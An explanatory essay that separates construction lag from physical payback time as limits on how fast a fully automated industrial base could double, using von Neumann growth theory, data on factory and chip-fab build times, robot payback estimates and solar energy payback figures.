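# Construction Lag and Physical Payback Time as Separate Limits on How Fast Industrial Capital Can Double

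## The doubling time of an industrial base that builds its own machines

An industrial base is the stock of factories, machines, mines, power stations and transport equipment that an economy uses to make physical goods, and its doubling time is how long that stock takes to double. Until now, doubling time has depended heavily on how many workers there were to run the equipment and how much of the output households consumed. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, construction lag and physical payback time would matter far more. Construction lag, or build time, is the time from the first commitment of materials to a plant until its first useful output. Physical payback time is how long a working plant takes to produce goods equal to those used to build it, after covering its running inputs. Writers on artificial intelligence and economic growth use both measures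 and sometimes confuse them.

### Growth by reinvestment

Imagine a base of 100 identical factories whose only product is the goods for building more such factories. Its capital is the durable things used year after year, such as halls, machine tools, cranes and robots. Running inputs are what the factories use up as they work, such as electricity, lubricants and raw steel, and the factories supply these to one another. Capital also wears out. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US data on this in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on growth after full automation. In those data, equipment typically depreciates by 10 to 20 percent a year and structures by 2 to 4 percent.

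Suppose the 100 factories turn out goods at a rate that would build 150 factories a year. Running inputs take 70 of those 150 and replacing worn-out capital takes another 10, which leaves a surplus of 70. If all of the surplus is reinvested, meaning that it becomes new capital and none is consumed, the base grows at a rate of 70 factories for every 100, or 0.7 a year.

By the end of the year, however, the base has 201 factories rather than 170, because factories built in January help to build the ones that open in February, and the surplus grows with the base. Counted at the end of each quarter, the 100 factories become 119, then 142, 169 and 201. The last quarter adds 32 factories and the first only 19, although no factory has become more productive. This is exponential growth, in which the base grows at a rate proportional to its size. A base that starts at size K has size K·e^(gt) after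 t years, where g is the continuous yearly growth rate. It doubles when e^(gt) = 2, so the doubling time is T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g.

| Growth rate g (per year) | Increase over one year | Doubling time T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 23 years |
| 0.35 | 42% | 2 years |
| 0.7 | 101% | 1 year |
| 1.4 | 306% | 6 months |

A continuous growth rate of 0.7 per year doubles an economy in about one year. An economy that ended each year 70 percent larger than it began would take about 1.3 years. The two measures are easy to confuse, but the difference hardly matters at the growth rates of ordinary economies, where a continuous rate of 0.03 is nearly the same as growth of 3 percent a year.

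The row for 0.35 describes the same imagined base when people consume half of the surplus. Growth is slower but still exponential, and the flow of goods to consumers doubles every two years along with everything else. In a decade, the base doubles five times and grows 32-fold, whereas it would double ten times and grow about a thousandfold if all the surplus were reinvested.

This arithmetic makes the simplifying but unrealistic assumption that every product goes to work as soon as it exists, and that a new factory needs no time for foundations, wiring or testing.

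### The maximum growth rate

Any real industrial base makes more than one product. Steel mills need ore, coal, electricity and machinery, and the machinery makers need steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such interdependent industries can grow. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* dates his paper to 1937 and its English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, to 1945. He began by observing that industries make goods "in the first place from each other", often in circles, with two goods each helping to make the other.

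His result is easiest to see with two goods. Suppose the mills in an industrial base could double its steel every six months, while the machine shops needed two years to double its machines. At those rates, most of the added steel would pile up unused. The base does better if it sends fewer of its new machines to the mills and more to the machine shops, which slows the growth of steel and speeds up the growth of machines. It can keep improving this way until both goods grow at the same rate and no further shift would raise that rate. This maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest steady growth that a set of production methods allows when all output is reinvested. Where there are several ways to make a good, the calculation also identifies the ones that a fastest-growing base would use.

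Von Neumann's model of an economy, as described in Peskin's *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (2019), does not distinguish producers from consumers. It contains only processes that turn input goods into output goods. This is an odd way to describe a society, but a reasonable way to describe an industrial base whose workers are themselves manufactured. Peskin's version already includes a production delay, but the delay is the same for every process.

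An industrial base can grow at the maximum rate only with the right mix of output, which present economies do not have. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output today and would make up about 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix that Binder calculates. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows the change from one mix to the other. It finds that energy output, the author's preferred single proxy for the size of the economy, would take roughly four years to double the first time after full automation and about half as long the second time. An automated economy that could eventually double every year would therefore grow more slowly at first.

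### Why automation raises the question

If each of the 100 imagined factories needs a human crew and there are exactly 100 crews, the base can still build a hundred-and-first factory but has nobody to run it. More capital is then nearly worthless, so it makes sense to replace what wears out and consume the rest. Today's economy is close to this case, according to Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a magazine essay that presents the results of his series. People consume about four-fifths of what the US economy produces, and most of what they reinvest goes to replacing old capital. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give much the same explanation in a footnote to *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought: only a small part of today's capital makes more capital, and factories need human operators.

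If AI can do the whole of a worker's job, with robots for the physical part, the size of the human workforce no longer limits how fast the industrial base can grow. Labour becomes what Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call "accumulable", meaning that its stock can grow through the reinvestment of output. The base can make robots just as it makes cranes, so its growth depends on how fast its capital, including the robots, can reproduce itself.

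Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would save its price in wages in about six weeks, and his essay concludes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. The tables in the series, however, show a sizable effect. With existing plants working their present hours, a tenfold rise in both costs lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, though that is still very fast by any historical standard.

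### The claim of a yearly doubling

Binder argues that a fully automated economy using the production methods of the United States in 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year. He gets this by applying von Neumann's calculation to government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The estimate assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself. It measures quantities of goods, and Binder does not convert it into a forecast of gross domestic product because automation would cause the prices used to calculate that figure to collapse. With construction lags included, he still finds a doubling time well under two years. He puts the doubling time at 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output.

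Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure a year earlier with a simpler calculation. They compare a factory's value with the value it adds each year. A $1 billion factory that produces $1 billion of new capital a year suggests a doubling time of one year, and one that produces half a billion suggests two years. This is a rough rule. If new capital went to work at once and nothing wore out, the first factory would grow at a continuous rate of 1 a year and double in 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. The rule gives exactly one year only if all the year's products stand idle until the year ends. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough note in which they have limited confidence, and their conclusion varies accordingly, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix.

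Other writers support the general idea more than the number. Binder's series lists a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson among the estimates it agrees with. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise that paper as predicting growth on the order of 40 percent a year once machine intelligence is in wide use, which would double output in about two years. In their own review, they examine whether AI could bring growth above 30 percent a year, which would double output in less than 2.6 years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of the century at about even, but warn against high confidence in that estimate.

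Most economists expect far less, a few percentage points of extra growth at best. Binder replies that these forecasts tacitly assume full automation will not happen, which is a prediction about technology rather than economics. His reply has some merit, but his own analysis assumes full automation, so it cannot be evidence that full automation is likely. Vasco Grilo made this point in September 2026 when he reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* He thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

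Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised more specific doubts when the first part appeared on the forum LessWrong. One asked who would want all these goods, since production today ends with a human buyer and nobody buys a car every other day. The maximum growth rate is calculated assuming full reinvestment, so it does not resolve this objection. Binder argues in the essay that rival states and companies would reinvest most of their output for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but it is based on politics rather than the production tables.

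Another reader suspected that factories for advanced computer chips would limit overall growth. The author answered that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production". The reader was not persuaded, and replied that the outcome depended on whether more spending could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry.

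### Two plants

That exchange is about whether high output can make up for a long wait. The same question arises for any industrial base that builds itself, and two hypothetical plants help to illustrate it. Plant A takes three years to build and, once running, needs three months to produce everything required for a copy of itself. Plant B takes three months to build but needs three years to produce everything required for a copy. Neither plant wears out.

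One industrial base starts with a single working Plant A, and another starts with a single working Plant B. In both, each plant's output accumulates until there is enough to build a whole copy. Construction then begins, and output starts accumulating for the next copy. Plant A produces enough for its first copy in three months, and the copy opens three years later. Plant B takes three years to produce enough, and its copy opens three months after that. Both bases therefore open their second plant after 39 months.

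A construction manager might doubt that a base can grow quickly when everything in it takes at least three years to build. A factory manager might have the same doubt about a base in which each plant takes three years to replace what went into it. Adding construction time and payback time doesn't show which base grows faster, because the sum is 39 months for both.

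## Construction lag: the time from committing materials to first output

Plant A's three-year build time could start when the company announces the plant, applies for a permit or pours the first concrete, and end when construction finishes or when the plant makes its first product. Published figures use nearly all of these combinations, so the same American chip factory could have a build time of two years in one source and more than three in another.

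The growth of an industrial base depends on how long materials sit in unfinished plants, producing nothing, so build time, or L, runs from when someone commits materials to the first useful output. A fabricator commits steel by cutting it into girders for a particular plant, because the steel then has few other uses. Test batches that end up as scrap don't count as useful output.

### From permit to full output

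A new plant usually goes through permits and design, equipment fabrication, construction, commissioning and ramp-up. During fabrication, which often overlaps with construction, other factories make the plant's machines. During commissioning, engineers connect the machines, test them and bring them up to working conditions. Ramp-up is the period from first output to normal output.

Permits and design can take longer than construction, but they use almost no materials, so they normally come before build time begins. Millar, Oliner and Sichel (2012), in *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects*, studied more than 80,000 US offices, shops, hotels and warehouses. Planning took about 17 months on average, and more than 28 months when projects were weighted by cost, because expensive projects take longer to plan. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *On Commercial Construction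 Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, found a similar average of about a year and a half. They also found that developers abandon roughly 40 percent of projects at this stage, which wastes design work but very little material.

A base that expects to grow can also apply this year for the permits it will need next year. Planning time would still delay an unexpected boom, and it would count towards build time if a finished plant had to stand idle until it received an operating licence.

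Ramp-up comes after first output, so it isn't part of build time, but it has much the same effect as a delay. If output climbs evenly from zero to normal over six months, the plant loses three months of normal output, the same amount it would lose by opening three months later at full output.

### Queues for equipment

Order-to-delivery time, or lead time, is how long a buyer waits for a piece of equipment. Much of that wait can be time in a queue. Binder's series estimates that a power transformer takes about three months to fabricate, although buyers wait years for one. *The AI Cost Stack*, by the venture investor Tunguz, gives an average wait of nearly three years for the transformers that connect generators to the grid. The Project Production Institute's *Consequence of Lead Time on Capital Project Outcomes* reports that waits of over 24 months are not uncommon for major items such as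 pumps, valves and transformers, and that some oil-field equipment has been quoted at up to 48 months.

Suppose a factory finishes four transformers a month, each takes three months to build, and 132 orders are ahead of a new customer's. The customer waits 33 months for work to start and three more for the work itself, or three years in all. If the factory doubles its capacity, the total wait falls to under 20 months. Adding more capacity can shorten the wait further, but not below the three months it takes to build a transformer.

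Nobody cuts steel for this customer's transformer during the first 33 months, so the queue is not part of the transformer's build time. But it can add to a power station's build time if the station is complete except for its transformer, because the concrete, steel and machinery already in the station sit unused until the transformer arrives. A builder who knows about the queue can avoid this by ordering the transformer early.

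More capacity can remove a queue, but a builder who pours ten foundations at once still waits just as long for each one to harden. Binder's claim that higher production can make up for long lead times is clearly right about queues. Whether it also holds for the time a plant physically takes to build depends on how lag affects growth.

Binder therefore leaves order backlogs out of his equipment figures. He allows 9 to 12 months to assemble an aircraft and 12 months to build a ship's hull, even when the customer waits several years for delivery. Some economists have instead measured build time by the ratio of unfilled orders to deliveries. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, a study of investment projects in India, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) consider such measures suitable for smaller equipment but inadequate for large structures.

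### Effective lag

Effective lag is the average time between committing an input and that input contributing to output. Suppose a factory takes six months to build and builders add the same value of materials every week. The materials for the foundations are committed almost six months before the factory produces anything, and the last machines only a few days before, so the average lag is three months. Binder uses the same example in *The AI Industrial Explosion* to justify a rule of thumb that effective lag is roughly half of construction time.

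That rule assumes that materials go in evenly. If half go in on the first day and the rest evenly over the six months, the average wait rises to four and a half months. If a fifth go in evenly over the first four months and the other four-fifths evenly over the last two, it falls to 1.6 months. A plant with cheap walls and expensive machines could therefore have a short effective lag, since the machines go in last. The reduction is smaller if the machines took months to make, because their steel was committed well before it reached the site.

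Time between the last spending and first output adds in full to the effective lag. Suppose the factory with even spending also needs two months of commissioning after the last machine is in place. The build now takes eight months, but every input is tied up for two months longer than before, so the effective lag is five months rather than four, which is half the build time. Cutting a month from commissioning therefore reduces the effective lag by a month, while cutting a month from construction reduces it by only half a month.

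US data suggest that half is a fair approximation for the construction stage. The Census Bureau's *Construction Length of Total Time Statistics Methodology* describes a survey in which owners report the value of work done on their projects each month. The Bureau's figures for private nonresidential projects of $100 million or more that finished in 2024 and 2025 show about a quarter of the work in place six months after the month of start, and just over half after twelve months. Spending peaked around the end of the first year and then declined slowly.

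Based on those monthly percentages, the average dollar of work was done about 13.6 months after the start. Projects of this size took 28.2 months on average, so the average wait from work to completion was 14.6 months, or 52 percent of the construction time. The true wait is probably somewhat longer, because the most expensive projects carry more weight in the spending figures and tend to take longer. The calculation also leaves out commissioning and the time materials spent in other factories before they arrived.

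### Measured build times

Economists have measured build times since at least 1960, when Thomas Mayer published a survey of new industrial plants and additions to existing ones. Millar and colleagues report his results and those of a 1995 study by Montgomery, which used Census construction reports. *The Facts About Time-to-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) draws on newspaper and trade-journal articles about new plants built by firms in Compustat, a database of company accounts. Fernandes and Rigato used a commercial database of Indian projects costing more than 10 million rupees, which was worth $150,000 to $300,000 over the period studied. The most recent official figures for US factories are in the Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction*.

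*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares construction times for chip factories, or fabs, across countries. Its sample and average are given in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, has published more recent estimates, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

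| Source | Projects | Where the clock starts and stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer | US industrial plants and additions, 1960 survey | Start to end of construction | 15 months (mean) |
| Montgomery | US nonresidential structures, 1961–1991 | Start to end of construction | 17 months (mean) |
| Koeva Brooks | New plants of Compustat firms, 2000 study | Announcement to end of construction | About 2 years (mean) |
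| Fernandes and Rigato | 42,691 completed projects in India, data to 2022 | Announcement to completion | 30 months (median) |
| Census Bureau | US factory projects of $100 million or more, completed 2024–25 | Start to end of construction | 27.7 months (mean) |
| VerWey | About 635 fabs worldwide, 1990–2020 | Start of construction to production | 682 days (mean) |
| Exyte | Fabs in the United States | Start of permits and design to first wafers | 38 months |

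Only the fab figures cover the full time to production. The others end when construction does, so they exclude any commissioning that follows. Figures that start at an announcement include planning, which can make them longer than the build time alone.

The samples in the table are too different to show whether American builders have slowed down since 1960. Mayer included additions to existing plants, while the Census figure covers only very large projects. For manufacturing projects of all sizes completed in 2024 and 2025, the Census average is 11.3 months. It is 8.5 months for projects costing $1 million to $3 million and 18.4 months for those costing $10 million to $100 million.

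Larger projects also take longer in India. Fernandes and Rigato estimate that a project costing 1 percent more takes 0.18 percent longer, which implies that one costing ten times as much takes about 50 percent longer. Koeva Brooks found that build times generally did not depend on size. The difference may arise because newspapers and trade journals mostly report on large plants, and a sample without small plants would show less variation.

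The Indian average is about three and a half years, a year longer than the median, because one in ten projects took ten years or more. The database includes railways, canals and sewers, many of them public projects, so these delays are weak evidence of how long a factory must take.

Fab construction times vary less by location than their reputation suggests. VerWey's averages range from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, with Taiwan at 654. TrendForce quotes his US figure as 736 days, so American fabs took less than three months longer than Taiwanese ones on average. Exyte's more recent estimates, which include permits and design, show a much wider gap, with 38 months for the United States and 19 for Taiwan.

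Exyte's breakdown helps reconcile the two. It puts construction in the United States at 24 months, almost exactly VerWey's 736 days, beginning 14 months after work on permits and design starts. Europe also needs 24 months of construction but begins it four months sooner. Permits and design can therefore account for the whole difference between the United States and Europe, but not for all of Taiwan's advantage, because American construction alone takes longer than Taiwan's entire process. The article also attributes some of the delay to American builders not working on fabs around the clock.

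The best-known example of fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which Binder says was built in 168 days. He does not say when the count starts or stops, or whether it covers the whole site. If these are calendar days, construction took five and a half months, but if they are working days at five a week, it took nearly eight. Build times also depend on what was already on the site. A company that installs machines in an existing building does not have to lay foundations or put up the shell, so its time is not comparable with that of a plant built on bare ground.

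Emergency projects have gone faster still. Fernandes and Rigato mention the hospitals that Wuhan built within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic, with crews working day and night. The city brought in workers and machinery from across the country. A single project can take workers and machines from other projects, but an economy can't speed up every plant at once unless it has far more of both, as a fully automated economy eventually might.

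### What automation could shorten

The third part of Binder's series gives a detailed set of lags for an automated economy. It removes regulatory time and assumes that physical work matches the fastest speeds already demonstrated, with robot crews working around the clock and prefabricating much of each structure. The table below shows the main changes, and its figures for factory construction come from the first part of the series. The values in the last column are assumptions, not measurements. Most of them appear in the appendices, which Binder says he wrote with heavy AI assistance and which he describes as less polished than the main text.

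| Source of delay | Present value | Assumed value after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and other regulatory time | Varies | None |
| Building a factory | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 6 months |
| Commissioning in 19 industries, such as metals, chemicals and chips | Varies | About a third of the present time |
| Making most manufactured goods | 1 to 3 weeks | A third of the present time |
| Processing an advanced chip wafer | 90 days | 30 days |
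| Shipping | Varies | Between a third and three-quarters of the present time |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | Unchanged |
| Growing cell cultures for medicines | 30 to 60 days | Unchanged |

Removing permits would save a lot of time on some projects. CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* cites an official average of 4.5 years for the environmental impact statements that US agencies completed between 2013 and 2018, although not every fab needs one. Faster permitting depends on political decisions as much as on technology, because a government could still take years to approve documents that AI wrote quickly. Removing permits would also do little to shorten build time as defined here, because most permits come before anyone commits materials.

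Working longer hours would shorten construction. A site that never closes has 168 working hours a week, 4.2 times the 40 hours of a single shift. In a hypothetical 24-month build, 20 months depend on how fast crews work and four go to curing and testing. Working around the clock would cut the 20 months to under five but leave the four unchanged, for a total of nearly nine months. Also doubling the number of crews might cut the total to a little over six months, most of it for curing and testing.

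Better scheduling has produced smaller gains so far. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* reports that one North American fab project used AI scheduling to cut its timeline by two months, or 10 percent. This is a single case from a consultancy, and human crews still did the work, so it is weak evidence about what robots could achieve. But it suggests that planning software alone would not come close to the threefold reductions in the table.

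Better evidence that present build times are partly a choice comes from India. From 2015, audits by the central bank forced some commercial banks to set aside more money against bad loans, and firms that relied on those banks could borrow less. Fernandes and Rigato found that firms more exposed to the affected banks started fewer new projects but finished their ongoing ones sooner. They argue that scarce credit made early revenue more valuable, so firms paid to speed up projects that were nearly complete. The effect was modest, with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raising the rate at which firms completed projects by 6 percent. Still, the finding supports the idea that builders would hurry more in an economy where waiting was very expensive.

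### Times that chemistry and physics set

Some construction steps would take as long for a robot crew as for a human one. Concrete hardens through hydration, a chemical reaction between cement and water. Refractories, the heat-resistant linings of furnaces, have to dry and heat up slowly because trapped steam can crack them. Refineries and chemical plants have to condition their catalysts before they work normally. Binder lists all three as limits on how far automation can shorten construction.

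Individually, these times are short. Two weeks of curing is less than 2 percent of the 27.7 months that a large US factory takes to build. But the times add up when one step has to wait for another, as when builders can't load one floor of a building until the floor below is strong enough. Prefabrication shortens the build because concrete sections, which still need two weeks to cure, can do so in a factory while other work continues on the site.

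Chip production is a harder case. A wafer, the disc of silicon on which a fab makes chips, takes about 90 days to go through the plant. A new fab also has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, by running wafers, studying the failures and adjusting the process. If each round had to wait for finished wafers from the last, four rounds would take about a year, however quickly an AI analysed the results. If wafers took 30 days, as Binder assumes, four rounds would take four months. Whether 30 days is possible depends on how much of the 90 days a wafer spends waiting between machines, because adding machines could remove the waiting but would not speed up the processing.

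The forum post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* emphasizes such limits and proposes that even human-level AI with humanoid robots might raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20 to 30 percent over the next two to three years. Its argument about yield is strong, since experiments on physical wafers take time. But it also relies on lead times of 12 to 18 months for the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and some of that time may be spent waiting behind other orders. More machine-making capacity would shorten that wait, although probably not within two or three years.

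Building faster can also make a plant more expensive. During the Second World War, crews worked around the clock to finish the Pentagon ahead of schedule, and Fernandes and Rigato cite a final cost of $63 million against a budget of $35 million. Overtime pay would matter little if robots did the work. But if hurrying requires more cranes and temporary structures and wastes more materials, each plant takes more goods to build, which lengthens its physical payback time.

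## Physical payback time: how long a plant takes to reproduce its own cost

After covering running inputs and replacement, the 100 imagined factories produce enough to build 70 more a year. At that rate, they need 100/70 years, or about 17 months, to produce the goods for another 100 factories. This is their physical payback time, P. It is longer than their one-year doubling time because it leaves out what the new factories produce. If every product is put to use immediately, the growth rate is 1/P and the doubling time is about 0.69 × P.

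Payback counts from the day a plant is working, which is why Plant A's is only three months despite its long build time.

Service life strongly affects growth only when it is close to the payback time. A plant with a one-year payback time that lasts 20 years produces twenty times what went into it. Extending its life to 40 years would double its total output, but the base would grow only slightly faster, because the only gain each year would be fewer replacements. If plants wear out before their payback time, the base shrinks.

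Investors also use "payback" to mean the time an asset takes to earn back its price. This financial payback can differ greatly from physical payback. A toll bridge might earn back its price in ten years without producing any steel or concrete.

### The six-week robot

Binder's six-week payback time for a $30,000 robot is financial. *The AI Industrial Explosion* values the robot's work at $30 an hour for nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, which comes to about $260,000.

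The result depends heavily on both prices. Humanoid robots now cost a few hundred thousand dollars, partly because companies make them in small numbers. A $200,000 robot would take nine months to repay its cost. Binder thinks mass production could plausibly bring the cost below $100,000, which would cut the payback time to less than five months.

A robot saves its owner the $30 human wage only while robots are scarce. Once robots can do all the work, competition pushes the price of an hour's work down towards the cost of supplying it, which Binder's series estimates at roughly 8 percent of today's wage. At $2.40 an hour, the robot would earn about $21,000 a year and take 17 months to repay $30,000, although it has the same parts and does the same work. The price of robots would also change, so 17 months is only an illustration. But investors would keep adding robots until the robots earned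 no more than other machines, so a six-week payback could not last.

Binder uses the same method to estimate a payback of about a week for a server that replaces office workers. That figure has an additional weakness, because it depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the estimate Binder uses for this has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If it took 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, the payback would be about two years.

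The robot calculation also omits most of the factories that a growing supply of robots would need. A price of $30,000 normally includes a share of the factory's cost, but that share is small when sales grow slowly. Suppose a factory that makes 10,000 robots a year costs $600 million, or $60,000 for each robot of yearly output. To raise output by 3 percent, the maker adds capacity for 300 more robots for $18 million, or $1,800 for each robot it makes that year. To double output within the year, it has to add a second $600 million factory, which adds $60,000 per robot, twice the robot's price. The suppliers of motors, steel and electricity have to expand too.

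Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year includes the factories, and so does Binder's growth calculation. With plants working their present hours, Binder's calculation gives a maximum growth rate of 0.61 a year if labour were free and 0.56 if the economy has to build robots and computers to do the work. The payback time of the whole economy is therefore about 1.6 years without the robots and computers and 1.8 years with them, so the other machines and buildings account for most of it.

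### Own-good and whole-system payback

Own-good payback time counts only one product, such as the steel needed to build a steel mill, while whole-system payback time counts all the goods a base needs to reproduce itself. The two can differ greatly even in a base that makes only steel and machines. The payback table below shows what such a base needs to expand.

| Goods needed | To make one more tonne of steel a year | To make one more machine a year |
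|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.1 tonnes | 0.8 tonnes |
| Machines | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Each entry includes goods that suppliers use up in production, such as the steel that wears off their cutting tools. It excludes the goods needed to expand the suppliers' plants. If the mills need more machines than the machine shops can make, the second column gives the goods needed to enlarge the shops.

The diagonal entries are the own-good paybacks, the time each kind of plant takes to produce as much of its own good as was used to build it. Building capacity for one tonne of steel a year takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, which that capacity can produce in 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The payback for machines is also 0.1 years. If nothing else were needed, the base could double every 25 days.

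But the mill also needs 0.8 machines, and the machine shop needs 0.8 tonnes of steel. A base that makes one tonne of steel and one machine a year therefore needs 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 tonnes of steel and 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 machines to build a copy of itself. It takes 0.9 years to produce them, so the whole-system payback is nine times as long as either own-good payback. The maximum growth rate is 1/0.9, or 1.11 a year, at which the base doubles in about seven and a half months.

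The whole-system payback is the largest eigenvalue of the payback table. For two goods with the same own-good payback p and off-diagonal entries a and b, it equals p + √(ab). Here that is 0.1 + √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.9 years. Counting machines in pairs would change the off-diagonal entries to 1.6 and 0.4, but their product would still be 0.64, so the payback would still be 0.9 years.

A price change affects a table in dollars the same way a change of unit affects this one. If machines became half as expensive, the off-diagonal entries would change but the payback times would not. Binder can therefore calculate a physical growth rate from tables in dollars, while the six-week robot payback depends on the wage. The argument assumes that each industry sells one product at one price, so it holds only approximately for real tables, which combine many products in each industry.

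An own-good payback still sets an upper limit on growth. Suppose a base makes x tonnes of steel a year and grows at rate g. Each year it adds capacity for another gx tonnes, and building that capacity takes gxP tonnes of steel, where P is steel's own-good payback. The base cannot use more steel than it makes, so gxP is at most x, and g is at most 1/P.

For the two-good base, that limit is 10 a year, far above the true rate of 1.11. At the true rate, expanding the mills takes only 11 percent of the steel, and the other 89 percent goes to expanding the machine shops. A long own-good payback therefore proves that a base must grow slowly, but a base with a short one may have to grow slowly too.

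### Payback times in the US economy

The fourth part of Binder's series calculates own-good paybacks for US industries from the 2017 production tables. It assumes full automation, plants that run around the clock with realistic downtime, and no offices or other capital that exist only for human workers. One version keeps today's energy sources, while the other replaces fossil fuels with electricity from large solar plants. Neither includes construction lags.

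| Sector | Payback with today's energy sources (years) | Payback if electrified and solar-built (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.57 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Material-handling equipment | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| **Whole system** | **0.87** | **2.1** |
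| **Maximum growth rate (per year)** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

With today's energy sources, every sector in the table has a payback time of six weeks or less when only its own product is counted, but the payback time for the whole system is more than ten months. If machine tools needed only other machine tools, they could grow at a rate of more than 12 per year. The actual maximum is less than a tenth of that because they also need steel, buildings, electronics and many other products.

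Electric power changes the most, from a payback of 30 days to one of 19 months. Part of the reason is that own-good payback counts only one product. Today, much of the energy for making steel, cement and glass comes from burning fuel, which doesn't count towards the electricity needed to build a power station. After electrification, the same heat comes from electricity and does count. The change to solar plants also lengthens the payback, because they contain a lot of energy-intensive material for the power they produce. Conversely, the payback for oil and gas falls because building a well takes much less oil and gas, not because wells become ten times more productive.

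Binder describes energy production as the most tightly bottlenecked part of the economy, which is a fair description of the solar version. Multiplying the 1.57-year payback by the growth rate of 0.48 shows that about three-quarters of all electricity would go, directly or through materials, into building more power plants. With today's energy sources, the same calculation gives about 9 percent. Binder finds that even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machinery and materials would then set the limit.

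The faster version would be hard to sustain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Drillers also need more equipment per barrel as they move to deeper and poorer deposits, which lengthens the payback time well before the oil runs out. In an earlier calculation in which the capital still serves human workers, a fivefold rise in the equipment needed for oil and gas cuts the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.58.

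### The energy payback of solar panels

Energy researchers regularly publish own-good paybacks for solar power, and recent estimates are mostly close to one year. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems (ISE) in Germany, gives a payback of about one year, depending on location, and a service life of about 20 years. The previous year's edition (Fraunhofer ISE, 2025) compares northern and southern Europe.

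*Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024), written for the International Energy Agency's solar programme, compares types of rooftop panel. It gives a payback time of 1.0 years for monocrystalline silicon, the usual material, down from 1.2 years in Frischknecht's 2022 report for the same programme, *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems*. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024), from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), covers large solar plants in the United States whose panels turn to follow the sun. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives older Fraunhofer estimates for one Chinese-made panel in different countries.

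| Source | Solar system | Energy payback time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Stucki and colleagues | European rooftop, monocrystalline silicon | 1.0 |
| Stucki and colleagues | European rooftop, cadmium telluride | 0.8 |
| Fraunhofer ISE | Made in Europe, installed in northern Europe | 1.1 |
| Fraunhofer ISE | Made in Europe, installed in southern Europe | 0.9 |
| NREL | Large US plants | 0.5 to 1.2 (benchmark 0.6) |
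| pv magazine | Chinese-made rooftop panel in India | 0.44 |
| pv magazine | The same panel in Canada | 1.42 |

Analysts usually calculate these figures in primary energy, which for electricity means the fuel that power stations burn to generate it. They convert the electricity used to make the panels into its fuel equivalent, add the fuel that factories burn for heat, and convert the panels' output in the same way. Fraunhofer ISE assumes a grid efficiency of 35 percent in its historical comparison, so each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity counts as almost three kilowatt-hours of fuel. The figures therefore do not mean that a solar plant delivers as much electricity in a year as an all-electric economy would need to build it.

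Suppose a solar plant delivers 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, and making the plant takes 700 kWh of electricity and 1,000 kWh of fuel for heat. The three ways of calculating its payback time give very different answers.

| Method | Energy to build the plant | Energy credited each year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary energy on both sides | 3,000 kWh | 2,860 kWh | 1.05 years |
| Cost in primary energy, output as delivered electricity | 3,000 kWh | 1,000 kWh | 3 years |
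| All-electric economy | 1,700 kWh | 1,000 kWh | 1.7 years |

The primary-energy method suits a country that wants to know how soon a solar plant will save as much fuel as was used to build it. For a base that runs entirely on solar power, the relevant figure is 1.7 years, assuming electric furnaces need as much energy as the fuel-burning ones they replace. The three-year figure is too pessimistic for such a base because it counts fuel that no power station would burn. The difference between methods probably explains much of the gap between the published figures and the 1.57 years in Binder's table, which is calculated from purchases between industries rather than from the materials in a particular panel.

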